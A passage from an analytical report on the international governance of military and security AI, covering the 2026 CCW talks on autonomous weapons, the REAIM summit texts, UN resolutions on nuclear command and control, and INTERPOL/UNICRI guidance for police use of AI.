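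Small groups probably find it easier to agree on intrusive inspections, but these agreements don't necessarily last. The US-Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles scored 54, and both countries abandoned it in 2019. New START, which scored 57, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

New arms control agreements with independent verification have become rare. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) count 17 from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements in the study have no oversight. The team says that verification needs mutual trust, but also that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating. The second explanation is more convincing, since states that trust each other have little need for inspectors.

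In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) found no sign that strict inspections deter governments from ratifying agreements. Across the database, the number of verification mechanisms had no significant link to the share of signatories that failed to ratify. It also made no difference whether an agreement had two parties or many. They suspect that domestic politics matters more, as in the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. Selection is a problem here too, because negotiators tend to drop clauses that they know their parliaments would reject.

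Outside bodies may help rivals in particular. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, compared 22 agreements since the First World War to find which combinations of conditions led to success or failure. Agreements between rival great powers tended to fail if they left no role for a third party, or if they capped the size of national forces. Caps fix a balance of forces that later shifts. For example, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe set limits when there were two alliances, but one then dissolved and several of its members joined the other. Lippert's evidence is more relevant than Gray's because it is about security, but it is limited. The study's four yes-or-no conditions give 16 possible combinations, so there are fewer than two agreements per combination on average.

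Rules that make a treaty easy to leave may persuade cautious states to join, but they also give states that cheat a way out. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some kinds of withdrawal hasten an organisation's end, while the departure of a dominant regional power can prompt reform. North Korea's is the only departure from the NPT, and one case can't show whether a notice period longer than the treaty's three months would have helped.

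In security, the evidence for precise rules comes from individual cases, such as Iran's use of the old 180-day rule to defend its silence about Natanz. The evidence on funding is even weaker. It is plausible that earmarked donations let rich governments steer a body's work and that a shared budget protects its independence. The OPCW's members, for example, used a majority vote on the shared budget to fund investigators whom Russia opposed. But a shared budget also lets the IAEA's members keep its funding below what the secretariat says it needs.

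## Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva and the consensus rule

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They have not yet agreed on a binding rule. At their latest conference, in November 2026, roughly 100 states supported binding rules or were open to them. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one state could block such rules, and both Russia and the United States objected.

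The CCW is a framework to which its parties add protocols, each covering one type of weapon or problem and binding only the states that join it. Campaigners cite the 1995 protocol, which banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle. The protocol had 111 members by May 2026, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). But blinding lasers were a minor weapon that armies could easily do without. The parties last agreed to restrict a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on landmines.

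### From informal meetings to a draft text

The parties took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend. It first met in November 2017.

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven voluntary guiding principles, which contain no prohibitions. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for their use, and states should check whether new weapons are lawful.

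At the end of 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, which was to formulate, by consensus, "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that the parties wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. The December 2025 version (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) still included the caveat that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

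The talks moved slowly, partly because the expert group met for only ten days a year. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Support for negotiations grew faster. *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reports that 46 states had declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations by that meeting. By August 2026 the coalition counted more than 70, 66 of them parties to the CCW. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

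### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Most proposals take a two-tier approach, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest. France, Germany and several other European countries put forward a version in 2022, and the expert group's 2023 report took much the same approach.

A drone that searches a city for anything warm, attacks what it finds and cannot be recalled would fall in the first tier, because it can't tell a soldier from a child. A similar drone would fall in the second tier if an army programmed it to attack only tanks, for thirty minutes, inside an empty area five kilometres across, with an operator who could call it off. The treaty's supporters have in mind limits like these on target, time and place.

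A ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law adds very little, because using them is already illegal. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, such a treaty has almost no depth. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants two bans that would go further, one on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and one on autonomous weapons that target people. The second would rule out a drone that targets infantry, even if it recognised soldiers perfectly. In a working paper for the November conference, the ICRC complained that the experts had agreed on neither ban, although the first had wide support.

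### Arguments over single words

The talks have always concerned "lethal" autonomous weapons, but many treaty supporters want to drop the word "lethal". A drone built to destroy radar stations may kill the people operating them, and a weapon that only injures people can still break the law. Keeping the word lets armies argue that the rules don't cover a system aimed at equipment. The September report keeps it, since its definition covers weapons that can cause death.

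States also argued over whether a weapon must "identify, select and engage" a target without human intervention to count as autonomous. Earlier drafts read "identify and/or select". Suppose an officer marks a column of lorries as hostile and the software then decides which lorry to hit and when. This is an autonomous weapon under the earlier wording, but the December 2025 wording requires all three steps, so the army can reply that a human did the identifying. The September report also excludes any attack in which the person planning or carrying it out chooses the specific target and the timing. That is sensible for a cruise missile aimed at a particular bridge, but how much it excludes will depend on how specific the target has to be.

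The longest argument was about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To many treaty supporters, control means that a person can supervise the weapon and stop it. The United States has long preferred "judgement", which a commander can exercise once, before launch. The compromise phrase included both words, and "context-appropriate" let each army decide how much of either it needed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recorded that, before the March 2026 session, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for such control.

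The September report calls for "responsible" human command and control. This is close to the language of 2019, and an ordinary chain of command could satisfy it. The report also calls on states to limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, to make weapons possible to switch off where feasible, and to guard against operators trusting the machine too readily. These rules are useful but not new to the Pentagon, whose 2023 directive already required autonomous weapons to keep to the time and area their commanders intended, and to stop or seek operator input if they could not.

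### Who wanted what, and why

In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

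Russia holds that existing law is enough and that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests, according to the legal news service Jurist. Israel also opposed binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey resisted them as well.

Japan had explained its reasons in 2024. It had no intention of building lethal weapons that work without any human involvement, but it wanted effective rules that the technologically advanced states would accept. 日本時事新聞 defends that position on strategic grounds. In October 2026 Russia and North Korea voted against a UN call for negotiations and China abstained, so a treaty might bind Japan but not its neighbours.

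Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side. They wanted a new protocol within a year and argued that states should settle the remaining disputes during the negotiation, because another round of discussion would only repeat the last. France and Germany took positions in between. Both had joined a 50-state call in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. At the conference, France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument".

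日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the decision that the parties adopted:

| Proposal | What the experts would draft | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft by the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Draft mandate in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft by the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
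| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, opened on Monday 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda that day and would not let observers, including the European Union, take part. It had used a similar tactic in March 2022, when a dispute over the agenda pushed the expert group into informal talks. The parties to the conference also moved to informal talks. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and the final document records this without naming who objected.

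By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Some of these may not be parties to the CCW, and being open to negotiation is weaker than supporting a treaty. Even so, the proposal would very likely have passed under the two-thirds rule that OPCW members used to overrule Russia in 2018, since two thirds of the CCW's 128 parties is 86.

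*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and fits the news reports. The week began with a draft mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday, the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.

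The talks were due to end at six that evening but went on through the night, and the treaty's supporters kept making concessions. They first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, then gave up that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The parties adopted this version about an hour later. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states in favour of rules had feared leaving with nothing.

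The new mandate requires the experts to draft, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether the law needs developing. This is some progress, because the previous group could only collect elements. The parties also endorsed the September elements and agreed to pay for one more full-time staff member.

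The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and whether it will ban anything. In 2028 the experts have to recommend, again by consensus, what its legal status should be. Until then they have twenty days of meetings, the first on 1 March 2027. The seven states had wanted twenty-five days in 2027 alone.

### A paralysed forum, or the only one with the right members

The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised the outcome but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favorably. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.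 Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

The best argument for staying in the CCW is that its members include the states most likely to use these weapons. A modest rule that the United States, Russia, China and Israel all followed could protect more people than a strict one followed only by states with few such weapons. The CCW also keeps these governments talking to each other and to the ICRC, and it produced the September report, which they all accepted.

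But the consensus rule has serious drawbacks, and states do not need it to protect themselves from unwanted obligations. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. Instead, it prevented a rule that other states could have cited against it. Keeping the major powers in the talks is useful if they eventually accept limits beyond their present practice, but the September report contains few signs of that, at least for the United States. The major powers also benefit from delay while their armies build up stocks. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) notes that AI-assisted weapons are already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

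### How states left the CCW over landmines and cluster munitions

Treaty supporters have gone outside the CCW before. After the parties failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own ban. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and refused the exceptions the United States wanted, including one for Korea. The treaty came into force in 1999.

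More than 160 states joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, including former large producers such as Italy, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. This was a real change in conduct, because many of their armies had used mines and expected to use them again. The ban also seems to have influenced some states that never joined. The United States, for example, laid almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991.

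Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out too, and Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine. In 2024 the United States began sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. The ban held well among states that felt safe but less well among those next to a large military power that had never accepted it, which supports Japan's worry about its own neighbours.

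Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. CCW states failed to agree to open negotiations in 2006, Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008. States that joined the ban have since destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in the current war, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.

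In 2011 the United States and other large producers tried to pass a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states, many of them members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, refused because the protocol would have made newer cluster munitions look acceptable. Under the consensus rule, their refusal was enough to block the major powers. If the experts produce a very weak text on autonomous weapons in 2028, states that object to it can block it in the same way.

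Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban this way. Mines are recognisable, and campaigners could photograph them and the people they maimed. But a software change can let a drone that was flown by a pilot choose its own targets. An observer on the ground would see no difference, so governments that stayed outside a treaty would be much harder to shame, and members could not easily verify one another's compliance.

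### What the General Assembly could do

The UN General Assembly offers another way round the consensus rule because it votes by majority. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, with American support. A second resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to 3 and led to the New York consultations of May 2025. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee urged the CCW's parties to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States had changed sides by then and voted no, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus.

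These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly could also start a treaty negotiation itself or adopt a finished text. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked the text at a conference that required consensus, so within days its supporters took it to the Assembly, where it passed by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia never signed. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

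The Assembly offers UN authority and a seat for every government, which a separate process like Canada's does not, but opponents can use their seats to weaken the text. The 163 votes in October are a poor guide to how many states would join a treaty, because calling for negotiations doesn't commit a government to anything, and some of those that voted yes may be buying the weapons.

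## Voluntary principles for military AI

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons. They exclude targeting software such as Maven, which suggests targets for officers to approve, and AI systems for intelligence, planning and nuclear command. Since 2023 governments have drawn up voluntary principles for military AI more broadly, mostly at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third summit's text is the most specific but has the fewest supporters, and neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

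### Who signed at each summit

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), by the Geneva security institute GCSP, counts 57 states that agreed to the summit's Call to Action. They included the United States, China and every other permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), put the number of states that agreed at more than 60.

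More than 90 states sent representatives to the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, and 61 supported its Blueprint for Action, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States was among the 61. China did not support the Blueprint, according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*.

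Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending had signed its Pathways to Action by the close, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). By July, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45 signatories. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list.

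Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign. Spain's list of endorsers offers some circumstantial support for this. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are not on it, although they had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI two months earlier.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want restrictions but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not. That would explain a refusal to sign a strict treaty better than a refusal to sign this text, which would do little to slow an army down. But Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal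 obligation.

### From general statements to procedures

The table compares the Call to Action of REAIM (2023), the Blueprint of REAIM (2024) and the Pathways of REAIM (2026).

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | States will "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions | Humans remain responsible and can never transfer responsibility to machines | States and individuals remain accountable for acts and omissions; software supports human judgement but does not replace it |
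| Testing | Adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm | States will discuss rigorous testing protocols | States should write testing into doctrine and procurement, and link systems to the uses they were tested for |
| Training | Users should understand a system's limits, which requires training | States will discuss comprehensive training programmes | Operators and their commanders should train on a system before operational use |
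| Chains of command | No clause | No clause | States should set out clear chains of command, so that individuals are responsible for operations |
| Nuclear weapons | No clause | Humans should control all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No clause |

The clauses on testing changed most. In the 2023 Call to Action, states only observed that untested AI could do harm, and in the same sentence they warned that adopting AI too slowly could put an army at a disadvantage. The 2026 A Coruña clause describes a step that an army can take or skip. If an army has tested its target-recognition software on tanks in open desert and now wants to use it in a city, the clause says it should test the software in cities first. Nothing in the Call to Action would stop the army from skipping that test.

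The clause on human judgement is much harder to apply. The A Coruña text lists fatigue, training and the operational context among the factors that should determine how closely humans are involved, but it sets no minimum level of involvement. If an officer at the end of a twelve-hour shift looks at a strike recommended by software for forty seconds and approves it, the army and its critics can disagree about whether that review was an exercise of judgement or a formality.

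The A Coruña text also calls on states to keep audit trails, report incidents and consider lines of communication for crises. It allows for the possibility that artificial general intelligence will outpace their testing methods. Some clauses add less than they appear to. For example, the text calls for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, which a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires for any new weapon. Most states are parties to that protocol, but only a minority of them are known to have a standing procedure for the reviews, so the clause might still be useful.

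### The Global Commission's five recommendations

At the first summit, the Dutch government launched a Global Commission of experts to advise states on military AI. South Korea presented the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, at a Security Council meeting in September 2025. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, compares the commission's five core recommendations with the A Coruña text.

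States took up two of them. One was to base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law, and the other was to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. They left out the other three:

- a binding agreement to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge

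HCSS (2026), the Dutch research centre that runs the commission's secretariat, considers the A Coruña text's reference to the report a direct contribution to policy. But states took up only the two recommendations that closely matched what they had already said in Seoul, and the other three would have required a treaty or a new institution. RSIS says states left out the dialogue and the network because of the cost of running them, although the A Coruña text encourages regional centres and knowledge-sharing hubs.

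### Human control of nuclear weapons

The nuclear clause in the Seoul text repeats, almost word for word, a pledge that the United States, Britain and France made to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022. It covers "informing" a decision on nuclear use as well as carrying it out. Including "informing" matters because a president who decides alone may still rely on software that wrongly reports incoming missiles. The Global Commission's proposal would have been binding, but it covered only the decision to authorise nuclear use.

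RSIS (2025) named the clause as one of the three points in the Blueprint most likely to matter for future norms. The A Coruña text, issued seventeen months after the Blueprint, omitted it. RSIS now argues that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This only partly explains the omission, since Britain and France signed in A Coruña and had already accepted this condition in 2022.

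The UN General Assembly took up the same issue on 1 December 2025, in resolution 80/23. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, according to the operative text reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026). The United Nations recorded the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

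The three governments that had promised human control in 2022 voted against a resolution demanding it. They may have objected to the resolution's wider scope, which includes whole communications systems, or to non-nuclear states making demands about nuclear arsenals. Their votes don't show that they plan to let a machine make launch decisions. But outsiders cannot check the 2022 pledge, because they cannot see what software feeds a country's warning systems. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports experts' fears that false or corrupted data in such systems could lead to a hasty launch.

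### The American declaration

The United States announced its own principles at the Hague summit. It published the final version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in November 2023. By then 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China and Russia were not among them. The first draft had a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version did not.

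Under the declaration's ten measures, states should adopt principles for military AI, carry out legal reviews, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence systems, reduce unintended bias and make sure staff take appropriate care. They should keep documentation that their own defence staff can audit, and give each system a well-defined use. They should test systems throughout their lives and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Training should guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

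Much of this appeared in the A Coruña text more than two years later. The declaration goes further than the summit texts in one respect, since its endorsers promise to "release appropriate information" about how they implement the measures. But they set no deadline or format, and assigned nobody to read what they release.

Several of the declaration's measures, including those on auditable documentation, well-defined uses and switching systems off, closely follow principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The declaration therefore had almost no depth for the United States, in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. It could require more of a country whose army had no AI policy.

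The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 to discuss how to put the measures into practice. The declaration has no end date, so its commitments formally still stand. It is unclear how seriously the United States takes them, because it has since opposed or stayed away from most international work on the subject.

### The move to the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN. The General Assembly adopted their first resolution, 79/239, in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 states abstaining. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

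In June 2025, António Guterres reported back and recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI at the UN. Bruun and colleagues write that his report also recorded a complaint that initiatives outside the UN, such as REAIM and the American declaration, could fragment the work. RSIS thinks it is misleading to treat the UN process as a rival to REAIM, because the same two governments sponsored both.

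The second resolution, 80/58, passed by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025. Its main decision was to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but opposed this one, arguing that it risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over AI.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare 2026) describes the talks of 15–17 June 2026 as the first of their kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and participants agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador suggested that states use the next few months to consider what the General Assembly could do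 in the autumn.

The result was a third resolution, which the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). This is looser than the permanent dialogue the Global Commission had wanted.

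UNIDIR has meanwhile built something close to the missing expert network. In the summer of 2026 it set up a permanent centre on AI, peace and security. In October it announced a forum on military AI as part of the centre and began work on voluntary guidelines for the defence industry. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), but he was vague about what the forum would do. The United States and Russia both helped to fund the centre despite opposing the 2025 resolution, perhaps because a research centre cannot easily become a regulator.

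Votes in favour have risen from 159 to 171, while endorsements of the REAIM texts have fallen. These trends are compatible because voting for more talks commits a government to less than endorsing procedures for its own army.

### Have the principles changed what armies do?

There is very little public evidence that the principles have led an army to change a national policy, weapons review or training course. Armies seldom publish their weapons reviews or training materials. A policy that merely cites the principles would prove little about their influence, because the ministry might have written it anyway.

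The summits are also unlikely to have had a large effect on the leading Western armies, because of their timing. The Pentagon adopted its principles in 2020, NATO adopted its own in 2021, and Britain published a policy on defence AI in 2022, all before the first summit. More than half of the states on Spain's list belong to NATO. Any effect should be easiest to find among states that had no policy in 2023, but outsiders know least about those states' armies.

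The summit participants seem to have noticed the lack of follow-up, since the A Coruña text says it is time to start putting the earlier principles into practice. The day before the summit, HCSS and a Canadian research institute held a workshop on a management tool that records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed at each stage of a project. Participants used it to look for points in the life of an AI system where oversight might lapse, for example when responsibility passes from one organisation to another. This work is useful, but three years after states first endorsed the principles, it is still about how an army might apply them.

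The Iran war shows how little outsiders can check. The United States had promised to train its personnel against automation bias, but during the rapid strikes of the first day that training may have worked well or hardly at all. The declaration gives outsiders no way to find out beyond what the Pentagon considers appropriate to release.

Human rights experts and academics made a similar point from the start, noting in 2023 that the Call to Action was not legally binding and left out concerns such as AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The lack of legal force is probably a smaller problem than the weakness of review. The Financial Action Task Force's recommendations are not binding either, but its public lists helped to change laws in dozens of countries. REAIM has no ratings or lists, and even less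 review than the UN's counter-terrorism committee. Its future is also uncertain, as the A Coruña summit ended without any indication of whether there would be a fourth summit.

Supporters can reply that REAIM was never meant to carry out inspections, and that governments that have agreed on what testing or human responsibility means will find it easier to negotiate a binding rule later. Some of the A Coruña clauses could also make verification more practical. If an army keeps audit trails of how its software recommended a strike and who approved it, an inspector could one day examine them.

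Voluntary principles have become law before. In 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for outer space, and most of them became binding in the Outer Space Treaty four years later. But the United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries then launching people into space, supported those principles from the beginning. The two leading AI powers endorsed REAIM's text in 2023, when it required almost nothing of them, but neither was still endorsing its texts by the time states agreed on procedures specific enough for an army to violate.

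## Principles for AI in policing and counter-terrorism

Police, border and counter-terrorism agencies have voluntary guidance on AI that is separate from the principles for armies. Most of what UN bodies have agreed deals with terrorists' use of technology. The most detailed guide to how the agencies themselves should use AI is a toolkit from INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice. Its questions are more demanding than anything in the REAIM texts, but the agency that wants a system answers them itself and doesn't have to show the answers to anyone outside.

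### The Delhi Declaration and the missing third set

In October 2022 the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee met in India to discuss terrorists' use of new technology. Its members unanimously adopted the Delhi Declaration, which the committee describes as non-binding guidance. They then planned three sets of principles, covering drones, new ways of paying and raising money, and information and communications technology.

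The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee has finished two sets of guiding principles. According to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Aletihad, the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles of December 2023 say that states should cover drones in their counter-terrorism laws and strategies, study the threat, develop ways to detect and stop hostile drones, and share what they learn. The Algeria Guiding Principles followed on 6 January 2025. According to the committee's *Non-binding guiding principles*, they advise states to study how terrorists use tools such as virtual assets and crowdfunding, regulate these tools in proportion to the risk, disrupt abuse, and then evaluate the results, including unintended ones. The evaluation is a sensible addition because rules against terrorist financing have hurt charities.

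The set of principles on information technology, where most guidance on AI would belong, has not appeared. Work on it had not begun by the end of November 2025, according to Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *News Articles* (2026) announced nothing between July and September 2026. The subject is probably harder than drones because it touches encryption and online speech, on which governments disagree more. The delay matters because the Committee had intended the principles to include good practice for states' own use of new technology. The Global Counterterrorism Forum (GCTF), an informal group of governments, has also concentrated on use by terrorists rather than by states. In June 2026 its members made terrorists' use of AI and similar technology a priority, according to GCTF's *Prioritizing resilience to terrorist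 use of new and emerging technologies* (2026).

### A binding order to collect biometric data

The collection of biometric data is one part of this field that has binding rules. In resolution 2396 of December 2017, the Security Council ordered every state to build systems that collect data such as fingerprints and facial images to identify terrorists. States must use the data "responsibly and properly", terms the Council did not define, and respect human rights law. A year later the Counter-Terrorism Committee issued non-binding advice on how to collect and use the data while respecting human rights, recommending privacy impact assessments, oversight bodies and special care with children's data.

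David Scharia, an official at CTED, the committee's expert staff, defended this approach in a personal capacity in April 2026, in Just Security's *Global Governance of Emerging Technologies*. Fighters returning from Syria had carried out attacks in Europe, and governments thought the threat from Islamic State outweighed the risk of abuse. Treaties take years, whereas a committee can write principles quickly and revise them as technology changes. Scharia concedes "abundant fair criticism" of the results and cites complaints that the drafting was not transparent. The urgency explains why the order came first in 2017, but not why the detailed safeguards are still voluntary nearly nine years later.

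### The INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit

INTERPOL and UNICRI released their toolkit in June 2023 with European Union funding. UNICRI (2023) presents the toolkit's seven documents as practical help for agencies that already use AI, often with tools not designed for policing. *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (INTERPOL and UNICRI, 2023) sets out five core principles: lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. Human autonomy includes privacy and human oversight of the system. Fairness includes a way for people to challenge a decision, and good governance means keeping records that show who decided what.

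Two of the documents are self-assessments. The readiness assessment covers the organisation, for instance whether it has the expertise and procedures to manage AI. The risk questionnaire covers what could go wrong with a particular system.

Cansu Canca, an ethicist at Northeastern University whose work shaped the training, told Northeastern Global News that it starts with whether an agency needs AI, because every new tool adds a risk. Police in several countries have used the training, but there seems to be no public count of how many. Two EU-funded programmes, AI-POL and CT TECH+, help counter-terrorism agencies prepare to use AI. UNICRI and the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism run them with INTERPOL, and the programmes together support 13 states, about one in fifteen UN members, according to UNICRI's *Building Operational Capacities for the Use of AI in Counter-Terrorism* (2025). According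 to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and the Future of Counter-Terrorism* (2026), India and the United Arab Emirates organised an event on the programmes in December 2025, and Japan and the European Union joined them for a second in July 2026.

In February 2026, the Office of Counter-Terrorism presented the UN's first practice guide on AI and preventing violent extremism. Digital Watch's *AI governance takes focus at UN security dialogue* describes it as human rights-based advice on ethical, governance and operational risks. Such advice is at least as necessary in prevention as in policing, because software that looks for early signs of extremism may flag people who have done nothing illegal.

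### Face recognition at a border crossing

Suppose a police force wants to use cameras at a border crossing to compare the face of every traveller, about 20,000 a day, with a watch list of terrorism suspects. INTERPOL and UNICRI illustrate their lawfulness principle by applying a five-step test to software that searches suspects' phones for evidence of child abuse. The force could apply the same test to its cameras.

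It would first list the rights affected, mainly the privacy of all 20,000 travellers, almost none of whom are suspects. Next it would look for a legal basis. If national law doesn't clearly provide one, the force should not buy or use the cameras. Whether the law does so may be hard to settle. *Human Rights related to AI in Counterterrorism* (2026), a study published by the Geneva institute GCSP, points out that it remains unclear how human rights law governs AI in counter-terrorism.

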